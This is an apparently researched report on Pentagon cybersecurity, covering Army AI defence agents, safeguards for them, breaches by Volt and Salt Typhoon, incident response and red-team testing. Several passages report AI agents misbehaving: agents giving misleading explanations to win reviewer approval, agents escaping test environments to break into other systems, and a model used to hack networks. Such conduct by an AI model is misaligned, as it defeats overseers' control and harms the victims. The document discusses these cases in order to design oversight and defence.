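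Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to buy agents that respond to intrusions automatically. It came out of an exercise in which companies considered how to answer thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports 15 companies, while AFCEA, a military communications association, reports 14. The Army asked for proposals in August and received more than 100. In late October it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

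### General Stanton's conditions

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence and DISA, argued in a speech on 10 September 2026 that the department needs automation but must restrict it. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) describes the speech.

His first complaint was that for three decades the armed forces have not treated their networks as weapons and have put off maintaining them, even though they understand what it means for a tank, aircraft or ship to be ready. He said operators can no longer postpone patches or new operating system versions. He also wants them to have standard equipment and to train on it as combat troops train with their weapons.

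AI makes the neglect more dangerous. Defenders used to focus on critical flaws, but an attacker with AI can now chain several flaws that look insignificant. For example, one flaw might reveal a username, another might let any user read a settings file, and a password in that file might open a server. Stanton also said that the number of zero-day flaws, which attackers can exploit before a fix exists, had grown tenfold. He concluded that "static defenses will not work" against attackers who use AI.

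Even so, Stanton will not allow an agent onto his networks unless its operators know what it is doing. He expects them to understand programming and the basic rules computers use to exchange data. They should also work out the indirect effects of an agent's actions before they deploy it, perhaps on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. As an example of "an unacceptable risk", Stanton, a former infantry officer, described a soldier in contact with the enemy whose radio goes dead because an agent changed a setting.

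The demand for prompt maintenance conflicts with holding back routine updates for a trial, so staff should give each trial a firm end date.

The rule about understanding is harder to apply because, as Dotterrer and colleagues point out, the decisions of many defensive agents are opaque. If operators had to know why an agent chose each action, few current agents would qualify. Operators can realistically be expected to know every command an agent can issue and what each would do to the network. That favours agents with a short list of permitted commands.

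It also requires skilled people. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that the Pentagon is short of 24,000 cyber staff in a workforce of about 240,000. The department is making AI a required part of cyber staff training. This shortage is a reason to want agents, but it also leaves fewer people able to supervise them.

### The dispute over speed

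The main argument for faster adoption is the speed of attacks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argues that the Army will be at a disadvantage if its opponents use AI and it does not. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, says that the Army responds "at the human speed" and needs to respond at machine speed. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a September 2025 attack in which an attacker used Anthropic's Claude model to break into several networks with little human direction.

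They also argue that delay does hidden harm. Good rules for agents depend on experience of using them, which an organisation never gains if it waits for perfect rules. Meanwhile, a soldier with no approved AI model may paste a report into a personal AI account.

Michael Aaron Cody, an independent analyst, makes the opposing case in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026). He argues that more AI means more users, credentials, stored files and software connections, all of which an enemy can probe. His main concern is that millions of staff who use a conversational program every day will gradually become careless with it, and he thinks training won't prevent this. He cites research in which people often told such a program more than they would tell a person or a questionnaire. In an earlier essay for Small Wars Journal, *Corporate AI as the Military’s Weakest Link* (2026),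 he warned that temporary permissions tend to become standard practice.

Cody does not identify a breach that GenAI.mil has caused, so his argument is a forecast. The hospital phishing trial supports his doubts about training. But he too quickly dismisses the danger from the AI itself as science fiction. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

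The two sides are partly talking about different agents. An agent that blocks intruders has to act quickly because intruders do. An agent that drafts supply requests does not face a fast-moving opponent, and a unit loses little if a person checks its work before it goes out. The threat of rapid attacks therefore justifies giving a few agents narrow defensive powers, but not giving broad access to agents that do office work.

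### Six choices before an agent gets access

An agent is most dangerous when it can read outside documents, access sensitive data and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities makes theft much harder. For example, one agent could read suppliers' reports and pass only dates and quantities, in a fixed format, to a second agent that can see the unit's orders. The format would block instructions hidden in a report, though not a false quantity. The owner should also consider what the permitted files reveal when read together, because an agent can combine many unclassified facts into something that ought to be classified.

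**Changes.** The owner should list the commands an agent may issue and sort them by how easy they are to reverse. Griffin's agents are to have seven functions, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. A block can expire by itself, but a bad patch may stop a machine from starting. An agent should never be able to widen its own permissions. Least privilege applies to agents as it does to people.

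Each AI agent should have its own account and a named human owner, and the account should close when the owner changes jobs. If an agent logs in as an officer, it can reach everything the officer can, and the records will attribute its actions to the officer. Staff also need a register of agents. The NSA lost count of its privileged human users, and agents are much easier to create. An agent should not count as the second person under a two-person rule, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agent it is checking.

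**Logs.** The Army wants Griffin to keep a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action. A useful record also includes the documents the agent read before each action, so that investigators can find the one that redirected it. The agent must not be able to edit the record. Its own explanation of its actions is weaker evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues found that agents can give misleading reasons that win a reviewer's approval.

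Griffin's requirements include an undo function and a "master kill switch" that, at higher levels of autonomy, halts pending actions within seconds. Both are necessary, but they are not enough. If an agent acts every two seconds and the operator takes a minute to notice a problem, the agent will have taken 30 actions before the operator presses the switch. An undo function also cannot recall a file that has already gone to an enemy. Limiting the number of changes an agent can make per minute gives the operator more time. The switch also has to work when the agent has damaged the network, so it should not depend on that network.

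**Rehearsal.** Staff can try each type of change on a digital twin, then on a few real machines. The twin will be wrong in places. Dotterrer and colleagues note that simulations often give defenders complete knowledge of the network, whereas real defenders get partial and delayed reports. Staff should repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model, since the old version's record is weak evidence of how the new one will behave. Rehearsals should include hostile documents as well as honest mistakes.

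### A worked example: an agent in a unit in combat

Suppose a brigade uses an AI agent to watch for intruders on its radio network. The agent detects strange traffic from a relay, a radio that passes messages between headquarters and a platoon under fire. It estimates a 70% chance that an enemy controls the relay, and the signal officer needs five minutes to investigate. Should the agent disconnect the relay in the meantime?

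Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is correct, *L* the harm an intruder could do in those five minutes, and *C* the harm from losing the relay for the same period. The platoon loses its link whether or not the alarm is correct, so acting immediately makes sense only if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

In barracks, *L* might be 4 and *C* might be 1 on a common scale. Any probability above 25% would justify disconnecting the relay, so the agent should act. In the firefight, *C* might be 20 because the platoon could not call for help without the relay. If *L* were still 4, even certainty would not justify disconnecting it. But if the intruder could reveal the platoon's position to enemy artillery, *L* might rise to 40 and the threshold would be 50%.

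Griffin's administrators must be able to set "confidence thresholds" for different responses. The example shows why one threshold cannot suit both barracks and battle. The commander has to supply the values of *L* and *C* and revise them as the situation changes, because the agent cannot learn from network traffic how badly a platoon needs its radio. The agent's 70% estimate also has to be trustworthy. Staff can check whether about seven in ten past alarms with that estimate were correct, but an enemy may produce traffic to mislead the agent.

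The brigade could divide the agent's powers like this:

| Action | Who decides | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Examine traffic records and raise an alarm | The agent | It cannot read the messages themselves |
| Block an office laptop at headquarters | The agent | The block ends after ten minutes unless a person renews it |
| Change or disconnect a relay | The signal officer, after checking with the platoon's commander | The agent first shows which units would lose contact |
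| Change encryption keys, logs or the agent's own permissions | Authorised staff, without using the agent | The agent's account has no access to these functions |

If the officer approves a change to the relay's settings, the relay should return to its old settings unless the platoon's radio answers within 30 seconds. This protects the platoon from a mistake that the digital twin missed, perhaps because the platoon has moved behind a hill. But enemy jamming could block the answer and bring back the settings that let the intruder in. The officer therefore needs a backup communications link to the platoon before starting the change.

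An enemy might also want the agent to act, because making a healthy relay look compromised could get the brigade to silence its own platoon without any break-in. Sok raised a similar concern about Griffin, warning that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed. Keeping the final decision with the signal officer makes that trick harder but leaves a real intruder in place for five more minutes.

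### The Senate bill on commercial models

A bill in the Senate would give the Pentagon more information about the companies behind these agents. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand are the sponsors of the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described on 8 October. It would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. If it passes, the defense secretary will have 180 days to issue rules requiring them to:

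- disclose their security practices and who has access to a model's weights and training;
- report past sabotage, unauthorised access, evasions of safeguards and actions that a model took without prompting;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report national-security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

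Banks says the Pentagon needs this visibility to stop insider threats. Gillibrand says the department is moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill also provides for security guidance, but companies could choose whether to follow it.

If a supplier learns that its model has evaded safeguards elsewhere, every military unit that uses the model needs to know. The reporting rules would help, since no unit can find this out alone. But the seven-day limit starts only when someone finds that the problem is material, so a company could delay its report. Even 72 hours is a long time for an agent that can act every two seconds, so units would still need their own logs and a way to stop the agent.

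The threshold would probably cover the largest suppliers, since the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. It could miss a small company that connects one of these suppliers' models to a weapon's maintenance records. The reporting duties apply to contractors, so they would not require a report from a sergeant who builds an agent on GenAI.mil and gives it too much access.

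## Detect, contain and remove an implant

Logs and a stop button are of little use until someone realises an intruder is present. An implant can leave traces where it is stored, when it runs and when it communicates. Defenders have four main ways to find these traces.

| Method | How it works | What it misses | Can it find a dormant implant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signatures | A scanner looks for patterns from malicious code that someone has already analysed | New or altered code | Yes, if the code is known |
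| Unusual behaviour | Software or staff look for departures from normal activity | Intruders who act like ordinary users | Rarely, because it does so little |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | Staff compare programs and settings with an approved version | Anything already in the approved version | Yes, if they check the place where it is stored |
| Hunting | Specialists assume that an intruder is present and search for particular traces | Traces that nobody recorded or thought of | Sometimes, from signs of its arrival |

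Analysts discovered agent.btz in 2008 because it kept signalling for instructions. A sabotage implant with its own trigger may do nothing unusual until it acts. But its code has to be stored somewhere, so scans and comparisons can find it before then.

Comparing a computer's files with an approved copy fails if the approved copy already contains the implant, as it did at SolarWinds' customers. It can also fail if the suspect computer runs the check, because an implant that controls the operating system can give the scanner a clean version of an altered file. Inspectors should therefore read the drive from a separate, trusted computer. They need other tools to check firmware, the software built into components such as disk controllers.

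Hunters begin with a guess about what an intruder would have done. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 joint advisory with the NSA and FBI, describes intruders who made snapshots of a server's disk to copy the network's password database. A hunter can list every such snapshot and ask administrators to explain any that do not match a scheduled backup. This can work long after the intruders have stopped being active, if the logs still exist. CISA recommends keeping logs in a central system, which makes it harder for an intruder on one machine to delete them.

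### Volt Typhoon: intruders who rarely use malware

The intruders in the advisory were Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. The agencies confirmed that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a US island with major military bases. In some cases it had kept access for at least five years.

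The agencies judged "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. They reasoned that the group showed little interest in ordinary espionage, since after stealing passwords it did almost nothing except learn about the network and return to steal newer ones. In one confirmed case it had moved into a control system and could have moved into a second. The advisory describes access that could cause disruption but no actual disruption, so the judgment about intent is an inference, though defenders can't wait for an attack to confirm it.

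Once inside a network, Volt Typhoon mostly logged in with real administrators' accounts and used tools already on the computers, a practice called living off the land. It deleted selected log entries and may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. In monitoring data, this activity looks like an administrator's normal work. A stolen account gives an adversary the same hidden ability to act later as an implant does, though it is not strictly an implant, and a malware scan will not reveal it.

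Blocking the group's known internet addresses is also unreliable. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, describes a system called Silent Train, in which Volt Typhoon rapidly rotated its traffic among hijacked devices while infiltrating hundreds of infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports that the group built another network after a US crackdown and that researchers traced a three-year operation whose targets included defence networks. Even if the authorities shut down every hijacked device, the stolen passwords will work until each victim changes them.

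When victims share what they find, hunters can look for the same traces in other networks. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that the United States needs this kind of shared visibility into Chinese campaigns.

### The breach of Pentagon personnel data

The Defense Manpower Data Center holds more than 60 million personnel records for the Pentagon. A small number of unauthorised users had access to its records on 2.76 million living people and 294,000 dead people between October 2025 and July 2026, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). The records included Social Security numbers and job details. Like the files stolen from the Office of Personnel Management, they could be useful to a foreign spy service. Officials had found no misuse of the data by late September.

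*Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the centre discovered a flaw in a file-sharing system on 16 July, and that a later analysis showed outsiders had opened unencrypted files. No implant has been reported, but the case shows that outsiders can use a military system before anyone notices.

An active-duty Marine and a former Marine sued the department on 20 October. They claim that it ignored known cybersecurity flaws, Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before data breach, Marines’ lawsuit says*. According to Richards (2026), in *A new class action claims a Department of War data breach*, department policy requires system owners to check logs for suspicious activity at least weekly, and the plaintiffs allege that nobody did so.

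Nine months would include about 40 weekly checks. If each had an independent 5% chance of revealing the intruders, there would be only about a 13% chance that all 40 would miss them. Staff may therefore have skipped the checks, the logs may have lacked the information needed to reveal the intruders, or the intruders may have been active in only a few of those weeks.

The public evidence that the department knew about the flaw is weaker. According to Richards, the complaint cites a July 2026 inspector general's report that found the department's overall security programme had been ineffective for five years. The notice for the DoW Office of Inspector General's *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) says that the results do not fully represent the department's overall rating. It is also dated 16 July, the day the centre found the flaw.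 Less than three weeks earlier, the same office had published *Lessons Learned from DoW OIG Reports on Cyber Vulnerability and Patch Management* (2026), a summary of its past work on unpatched systems. The department had received general warnings, but neither document shows that anyone knew about this flaw.

### Salt Typhoon in the National Guard

Salt Typhoon, another group that US officials link to China, "extensively compromised" one state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo quoted in Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025). The group took administrators' credentials, network diagrams, a map of locations in the state and personal details of service members. It also collected the network's traffic with its counterparts in every other state and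 at least four territories. iTnews' *US National Guard unit 'extensively' hacked by Salt Typhoon in 2024* notes that China has repeatedly denied such accusations.

The stolen files could help the group enter other networks. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks* reports that the group took configuration files from other organisations in early 2024, and that someone later used at least one of them to exploit a flaw in another agency's network. Other states would therefore have to change any passwords and settings that the stolen files revealed, even if the first state cleaned its own computers.

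National Guard units in 14 states work with fusion centres, where agencies share information about threats, and in at least one state a unit directly defends networks. An intruder there might learn which attacks the defenders have noticed.

Gary Barlet, a former member of the Air National Guard who now works for Illumio, told Defense One that all US forces must assume their networks are compromised. Illumio sells security products, and the memo describes a deep compromise in only one state. Still, the assumption is sensible for any unit whose credentials or diagrams the group may have taken.

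These cases show how long a unit needs to keep its logs. A unit that deletes them after 90 days would have lost the evidence of how a nine-month intrusion began. We cannot tell from these cases how long a typical intrusion lasts, because journalists rarely report one that staff catch within an hour, and nobody knows how long an undetected one has lasted.

### Confirm, then choose when to act

Many alarms are false, so investigators should first look for supporting evidence from a source the suspect computer cannot alter, such as traffic records from a network device. They should not log in to that computer with a powerful account, because an implant may capture the password. They should also discuss the case by phone or in person, since an intruder who reads the unit's email would learn about the search.

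Once defenders have confirmed the infection, they can disconnect the computer or keep watching it. Watching may reveal the intruder's other footholds. If defenders remove only one of five footholds, the intruder can return through the other four and change methods. But the intruder keeps access while defenders watch. Waiting may be worthwhile if the implant is copying routine files and staff can cut it off immediately. If the implant can reach a weapon, a safety control or encryption keys, defenders should usually disconnect the computer. The commander should decide in advance who can order a disconnection at night.

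When staff isolate a network, they should cut off all known infected machines at the same time. They should leave those machines switched on, because some malicious code exists only in memory and disappears when the power goes off. Some implants may be set to destroy data if they lose contact with their controller. If that seems likely, staff can keep the implant connected to a simulated controller. The NSA used a simpler version of this method in 2008, when it sent agent.btz a reply telling it to go dormant.

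Investigators should copy memory first, then logs and drives, and record a hash of each copy. Copying a two-terabyte drive at 150 megabytes a second takes almost four hours. With 50 infected machines, they may be able to copy complete drives from only a few and have to save just the memory and logs from the other machines.

After isolating the infected computers, staff should change passwords from clean ones, or the intruder may steal the new passwords too. If the intruder copied the whole password database, as Volt Typhoon often did, staff have to change every password, including those that programs use. Windows networks also have a master key that protects login tickets. Administrators have to change it twice because the network can accept the previous key as well as the current one.

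### When cryptographic keys may be lost

An adversary with a stolen encryption key can record radio traffic from a distance and decrypt it without logging in to anything or leaving a trace, so staff cannot wait for proof of misuse.

The unit should immediately report the suspected loss to the authority that controls the key, which decides whether to withdraw it early. If it does, every station has to load a replacement, preferably at the same time, because stations with different keys can't communicate. The new key must not be sent encrypted with the old one. If an implant inside the encryption device took the key, technicians have to replace the device first, or the implant will take the new key too.

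Replacing the key doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Staff should assume that the adversary has read everything sent with the old key since the earliest date it could have been lost, and warn anyone whose plans or position those messages revealed. Old traffic may still be secret if the equipment created a temporary key for each session and then deleted it. Staff should also recheck orders that arrived under the lost key, since someone may have forged them.

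Suppose 300 radios share one key, and a crew needs ten minutes to reach each radio and load a new one. Five crews would need ten hours to rekey them all. Giving every pair of radios its own key would limit the damage, because losing one radio would expose only 299 of the 44,850 keys. But that many keys would be hard to manage, and nobody could send one encrypted message to the whole force. A middle option is to give each company its own key, so that most of the force can keep talking while one company changes its key.

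### Rebuild, then look again

Deleting the malicious file is rarely enough, because the intruder may have left others. Technicians should wipe the machine, install programs from trusted originals and then restore only the data. If the intruder was present for nine months and the unit keeps six months of backups, every backup may contain the implant. Technicians should also replace any component whose firmware they cannot verify. They have to close the original entry point before reconnecting the machine.

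The unit then has to look for the implant again, but seeing no activity is weak evidence that it is gone. If an implant contacts its controller at random, on average every 30 days, staff need to watch for about 90 days for a 95% chance of seeing a contact. In one case CISA describes, Volt Typhoon probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. If those were three separate visits at random times, staff watching for 90 days would have had about a 17% chance of seeing one.

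Staff can improve those odds by leaving some of the stolen accounts in place but removing all their access. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so any attempt to log in suggests that the intruder is trying to return.

### A worked example: six hours before an operation

Suppose a division is six hours from crossing a river under fire. Threat hunters find an unknown program on two of the 40 servers in its command network, which carries orders, unit positions and requests for artillery. Analysts think there is a 60% chance that the program is hostile and, if it is, a 25% chance that the enemy will use it during the crossing. The overall chance of such an attack is therefore 15%.

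The figures in this example are invented. Without an attack, the operation has a 5% chance of failing. An attack raises that to 80% if the staff have no practised backup, or to 25% if they have rehearsed with voice radio and paper maps and switch to them as soon as the attack begins. If the staff disconnect in advance, the chance of failure is 30% if they are unpractised and 10% if they are practised.

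| Situation | Chance of failure if the division stays connected | Chance of failure if it disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| No practised backup | 16% | 30% |
| Practised backup; staff notice any attack | 8% | 10% |
| Practised backup; staff miss half of attacks | 12% | 10% |

An unpractised staff should stay connected even though the program is probably hostile, because disconnecting would certainly cause the kind of disruption that the enemy has only a 15% chance of causing. They should disconnect only if the chance of an attack exceeds about 33%. If the staff have practised but might miss half of attacks, the threshold falls to about 11%. Practice also reduces the lowest available risk from 16% to 10% or less.

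The last row matters because an implant may falsify data without stopping anything. In Small Wars Journal's *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (2026), Travis Veillon, a former Marine, describes supplies that appear on the screen to be on their way but are going to the wrong place. He advises commanders to treat digital reports as one source among several and to keep manual skills. His essay is a forecast, not a study of units that have tried this. If 600 reports arrive every hour and each takes 30 seconds to confirm by voice, checking them all would occupy five people full time. The staff should concentrate on checking orders that nobody can reverse, such as orders to fire.

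The commander may also have options between the two extremes. The staff could isolate the two servers and the network's outside links while keeping the rest running, or the commander could delay the crossing by a day. These options exist only if engineers have built a network that still works with parts missing. Sarah Standard, a Pentagon test official, describes that aim in the presentation *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (2025) as "ensuring the mission continues even if the system is compromised".

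Disconnecting won't protect a plan that the enemy has already read. If the program has been on the servers for weeks, the commander may need to change the time or place of the crossing, which would be harder for a staff working by voice and paper. A sudden drop in network traffic could also warn the enemy that something is about to happen.

### Why units report late

A unit about to begin an operation has a strong reason not to report a lapse, because headquarters may respond by cutting off the network the unit needs. Staff may also fear punishment or doubt that anything serious has happened, and each supervisor may want firmer facts before telling the next. On USS Manchester, the officer who learned about the hidden dish did not tell the captain. Someone may instead try to fix the problem without reporting it, by restarting the computer or deleting a file, which can destroy the evidence.

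A delay in reporting a security lapse can increase the damage. Suppose an infection starts on one computer and the number of infected machines doubles every two hours. If a technician waits ten minutes to report the lapse that let it in, only one machine needs rebuilding. After 12 hours, 64 machines do, which would take 192 hours of work at three hours each. Segmentation may stop the spread sooner, but it would not help with a lost encryption key. If a soldier loses a radio containing a key on Monday and reports it on Thursday, an enemy who finds it may be able to read three more days of messages.

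Delays continue after an organisation discovers a breach. The personnel data centre found its flaw on 16 July, but a letter to one affected person was dated 18 September, 64 days later. Analysts needed some of that time to work out whose records the intruders had opened. The active-duty Marine who sued says fraudulent charges appeared on his debit card nearly a month before his letter arrived, though nobody has shown that the breach caused them.

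Units could report more quickly if the first report needed only the time, the machine and a sentence about what happened. Headquarters should also tell commanders in advance how it will respond. A commander who expects the security desk to isolate one computer, and to call before doing anything to the rest of the network, has less reason to delay reporting until the operation is over.

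## Test whether the defences hold

A plan to isolate one infected computer may fail the first time a unit tries it. Defenders therefore need to rehearse against a red team, a group of authorised testers who try to beat them.

### How a red team tests a military system

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether weapons work. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes two main kinds of cyber test. DOT&E oversees tests in which a team attacks a new weapon during its operational trials. It also pays for red teams to attack working military networks, mostly during exercises, under a programme that began in fiscal 2003.

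Before a test, the testers and the system's owner agree which equipment the testers may attack, what they may interrupt and who can stop the test. They need these rules because even a mild attack can be dangerous. In one test that GAO reviewed, the testers had to stop for safety reasons after using a basic technique, scanning a weapon system for weak points.

Testers usually begin by working openly with the system's engineers to find flaws. They then attack while the operators carry out a realistic mission. The red team seldom switches off anything important during an exercise. Instead, it can show the exercise's controllers that it could have, and the controllers can tell the commander that, for example, the supply network is down.

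The testers record whether the system kept them out, whether the operators noticed them, how the operators responded and whether they could restore the system. If nobody notices the attack, the testers announce it so that they can still measure the response.

### Outside and insider starts

A team that starts with a login and a seat at the console tests what someone can do once inside, while a team that starts outside tests whether a stranger can get in. The inside test is the relevant one for a malicious insider, a stolen password or an implant in a trusted update, since all three are already past the boundary.

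Suppose a team reaches the weapon's controls in 80% of tests that start inside a system, but has only a 10% chance of getting in from outside. It will then reach the controls in only 8% of tests that start outside. An owner who sees only those outside results may think the system is safe, even though in a system with thousands of operators, someone will probably make a mistake that lets hostile code in.

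A test that starts with insider access cannot replace one that starts from outside, because it doesn't measure how hard it is to get in. Its result also depends on the access the testers receive. An ordinary user's account mainly tests the divisions within the network, while an administrator's account tests two-person rules and the protection of logs.

Defences against attackers who can get physically close to a network need a separate test. DOT&E sponsors teams that try to enter secure buildings and then use whatever they can reach to attack the networks. The teams ran nine such missions in fiscal 2025 and found weaknesses at several sites that made a cyber attack possible.

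### What tests found between 2012 and 2017

The best public baseline is still GAO's 2018 review of weapons under development. Nearly all the major programmes operationally tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could have made their missions fail. The table lists the examples mentioned earlier along with others, each from a different weapon.

| What testers examined | What happened |
|---|---|
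| Keeping intruders out | Two testers got in within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One system kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders. |
| Noticing them | One team worked unseen for several weeks. Operators also missed a team that was deliberately "noisy". In other tests, alarms or logs recorded the attack but operators did not act on them. |
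| Responding | Operators tried to block one team, which easily got around them. |
| Recovering | The operators of one weapon needed outside help to restore it. |

The testers mostly used simple methods. Several weapons contained commercial or free software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

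Some programmes already knew about their flaws. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the new test team used the same flaws to take control. Officials said they had worked out a solution but had not put it in place, and they blamed a contractor's error. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier tests had found.

These results do not give a failure rate for weapons in service. GAO selected the test reports to cover different military services and types of weapon, and engineers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons reached troops. But the tests also missed things. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The teams generally imitated adversaries of low or moderate skill. The tests did not cover counterfeit parts, so they are little help in judging whether a weapon would withstand the compromise of a supplier.

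### The dispute over the results

Frank Kendall, who oversaw weapons buying at the Pentagon from 2012 to 2017, disputed the report's claim that serious attention to weapons' cybersecurity began only around 2014. "What they say isn't true," he wrote, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. He said the department had set requirements and run tests well before then, under the name "information assurance".

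Kendall's objection is about the department's effort and does not address what the testers managed to do. GAO also accepted that cybersecurity policies had existed for decades, but officials told it that the department had only recently applied them to weapons. GAO noted that the results from 2012 to 2017 should mostly reflect the older policies. Those results are therefore weak evidence about weapons designed under the newer policies.

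Other officials pointed to the protections they had installed. Staff at one defence agency were confident in their systems but could cite only a list of security controls, not test results. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Navy testers found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a satellite communications network, the Mobile User Objective System, in 2015 and 2016. Half had a high potential to let an intruder in. In 2018 General Dynamics, which was responsible for the ground systems, said it was confident in the network's security because the Navy had granted an "Authority to Operate". That document records an official's decision to accept the remaining risk. Engineers may have fixed many of the flaws by then, but only a new test could show how many.

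A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time a team takes to break in is a poor measure of security. A determined adversary can spend months or years on a target, so it hardly matters whether a password takes a few hours or a few days to crack. This is a good reason not to rank weapons by break-in time, but the time an intruder needs after getting in still matters because defenders can use it to respond. If operators take three days to notice an intruder who needs ten days to compromise the system, they still have time to save it, but they would be too late if the intruder needed only one.

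Some programme offices complained that the testers had received more information and access than a real adversary would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that testers need this help because they have less time and money than an adversary. The complaint is reasonable if the test is meant to estimate how easily an outsider could get in. It applies much less to a test that starts with insider access, since insiders already have access and often know the design. Outsiders may also know the design. In fiscal 2018 DOT&E had red-team specialists study information known to have been stolen from defence contractors, to work out how an adversary could combine it in an attack.

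### Yearly assessments since 2018

Since then, DOT&E has reported progress at the edge of military networks and less reliable progress inside them. In fiscal 2018 its red teams more often had trouble breaking in or keeping their access. They preferred stolen passwords to software flaws because using them was less likely to give the teams away. One team's access to a command's network let a different team attack another command that trusted the first.

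DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers 49 assessments from fiscal 2022. At two or more major commands, red teams could not penetrate or move around the headquarters network even after being given access to it. This is the most encouraging public result from tests that start with insider access. But exercises seldom allowed attacks realistic enough to put commanders and operators under pressure, so DOT&E had little evidence on whether units could continue a mission during such an attack.

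The next year's results were less encouraging. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* found that the outer defences were effective at most of the commands and services it assessed, but that red teams generally succeeded once past them. The two years' findings are compatible, because the defenders' earlier success was at particular headquarters, and some local defenders had better training and equipment than others. Commands almost always did better when DOT&E assessed them again, which suggests that repeated testing helps.

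In fiscal 2023, red teams also disrupted critical missions with fairly simple attacks that carried malicious data in radio signals. A test that covers only office networks would miss this route.

### What the fiscal 2025 report discloses

The cyber chapter of the latest report, published in March 2026, describes more than 70 events. DOT&E lists the following:

| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
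| Physical-security missions | 9 |
| Assessments of effects on missions during exercises | 16 |
| Cooperative network tests, joint attack-and-defence sessions and tabletop exercises | 12 |
| Assessments of cyber, electronic and other non-kinetic capabilities | 12 |
| Long-running red-team campaigns | 6 |
| Special projects, including AI | 17 |

The total of 72 is not a count of attempts to break into military systems, because the 12 non-kinetic events largely concerned weapons the United States might use against others, and tabletop exercises involve discussion rather than hacking.

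Red teams again found it harder to get in and stay in. Navy ships reported more incidents when red teams attacked them during training. The office attributes this to specialist defenders on board and responses planned in advance. But the office found weaknesses in how ships reported and classified incidents, and in how commands shared intelligence and deployed cyber defenders.

The chapter does not disclose how often red teams succeeded, how long operators took to notice them, how many tests began with an insider's access, or the total number of flaws found and fixed. Commands receive their detailed results in classified form. Individual weapons are also hard to judge from the report. For example, the Air Force finished two adversarial cyber assessments of the KC-46A tanker in December 2024, but the report does not give the results.

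Without success rates, nobody outside the department can tell how much of the red teams' difficulty is due to better defences. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E attributed the difficulty partly to a lack of time to prepare attacks. By fiscal 2023 the red teams had lost many of their experienced members, and the latest report still calls for giving them more resources. Repeating some of the same attacks each year, with teams of similar skill, would help distinguish stronger defences from weaker testing.

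There is even less evidence on AI. DOT&E describes working groups and an October 2024 event that paired attacking and defending AI systems, but its methods for testing AI are still in development. The cyber chapter does not describe a test of a tampered update or a model with a planted backdoor.

A list of flaws would help an attacker, but secrecy can also keep it from defenders. Officials on one heavily connected weapon programme told GAO that they could not learn about flaws in the systems it connected to, and some Navy ships had no facilities for receiving highly classified information. A commander therefore needs to ask for the classified results before deployment.

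### The 2025 cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require or that other offices duplicated. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. The number of posts later rose to 45.

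Hegseth's memo said unnecessary functions were "affecting our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year. That November he gave a broader justification for faster buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, getting a useful weapon late may put troops in more danger than getting it with some flaws.

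The cyber assessment team lost less than most of the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) shows the team's authorised posts falling from ten to five, then recovering to nine by January 2026. The land weapons section fell from 19 posts to four and recovered only to five. That loss also matters for cybersecurity, because staff in such sections oversee the testing of individual weapons.

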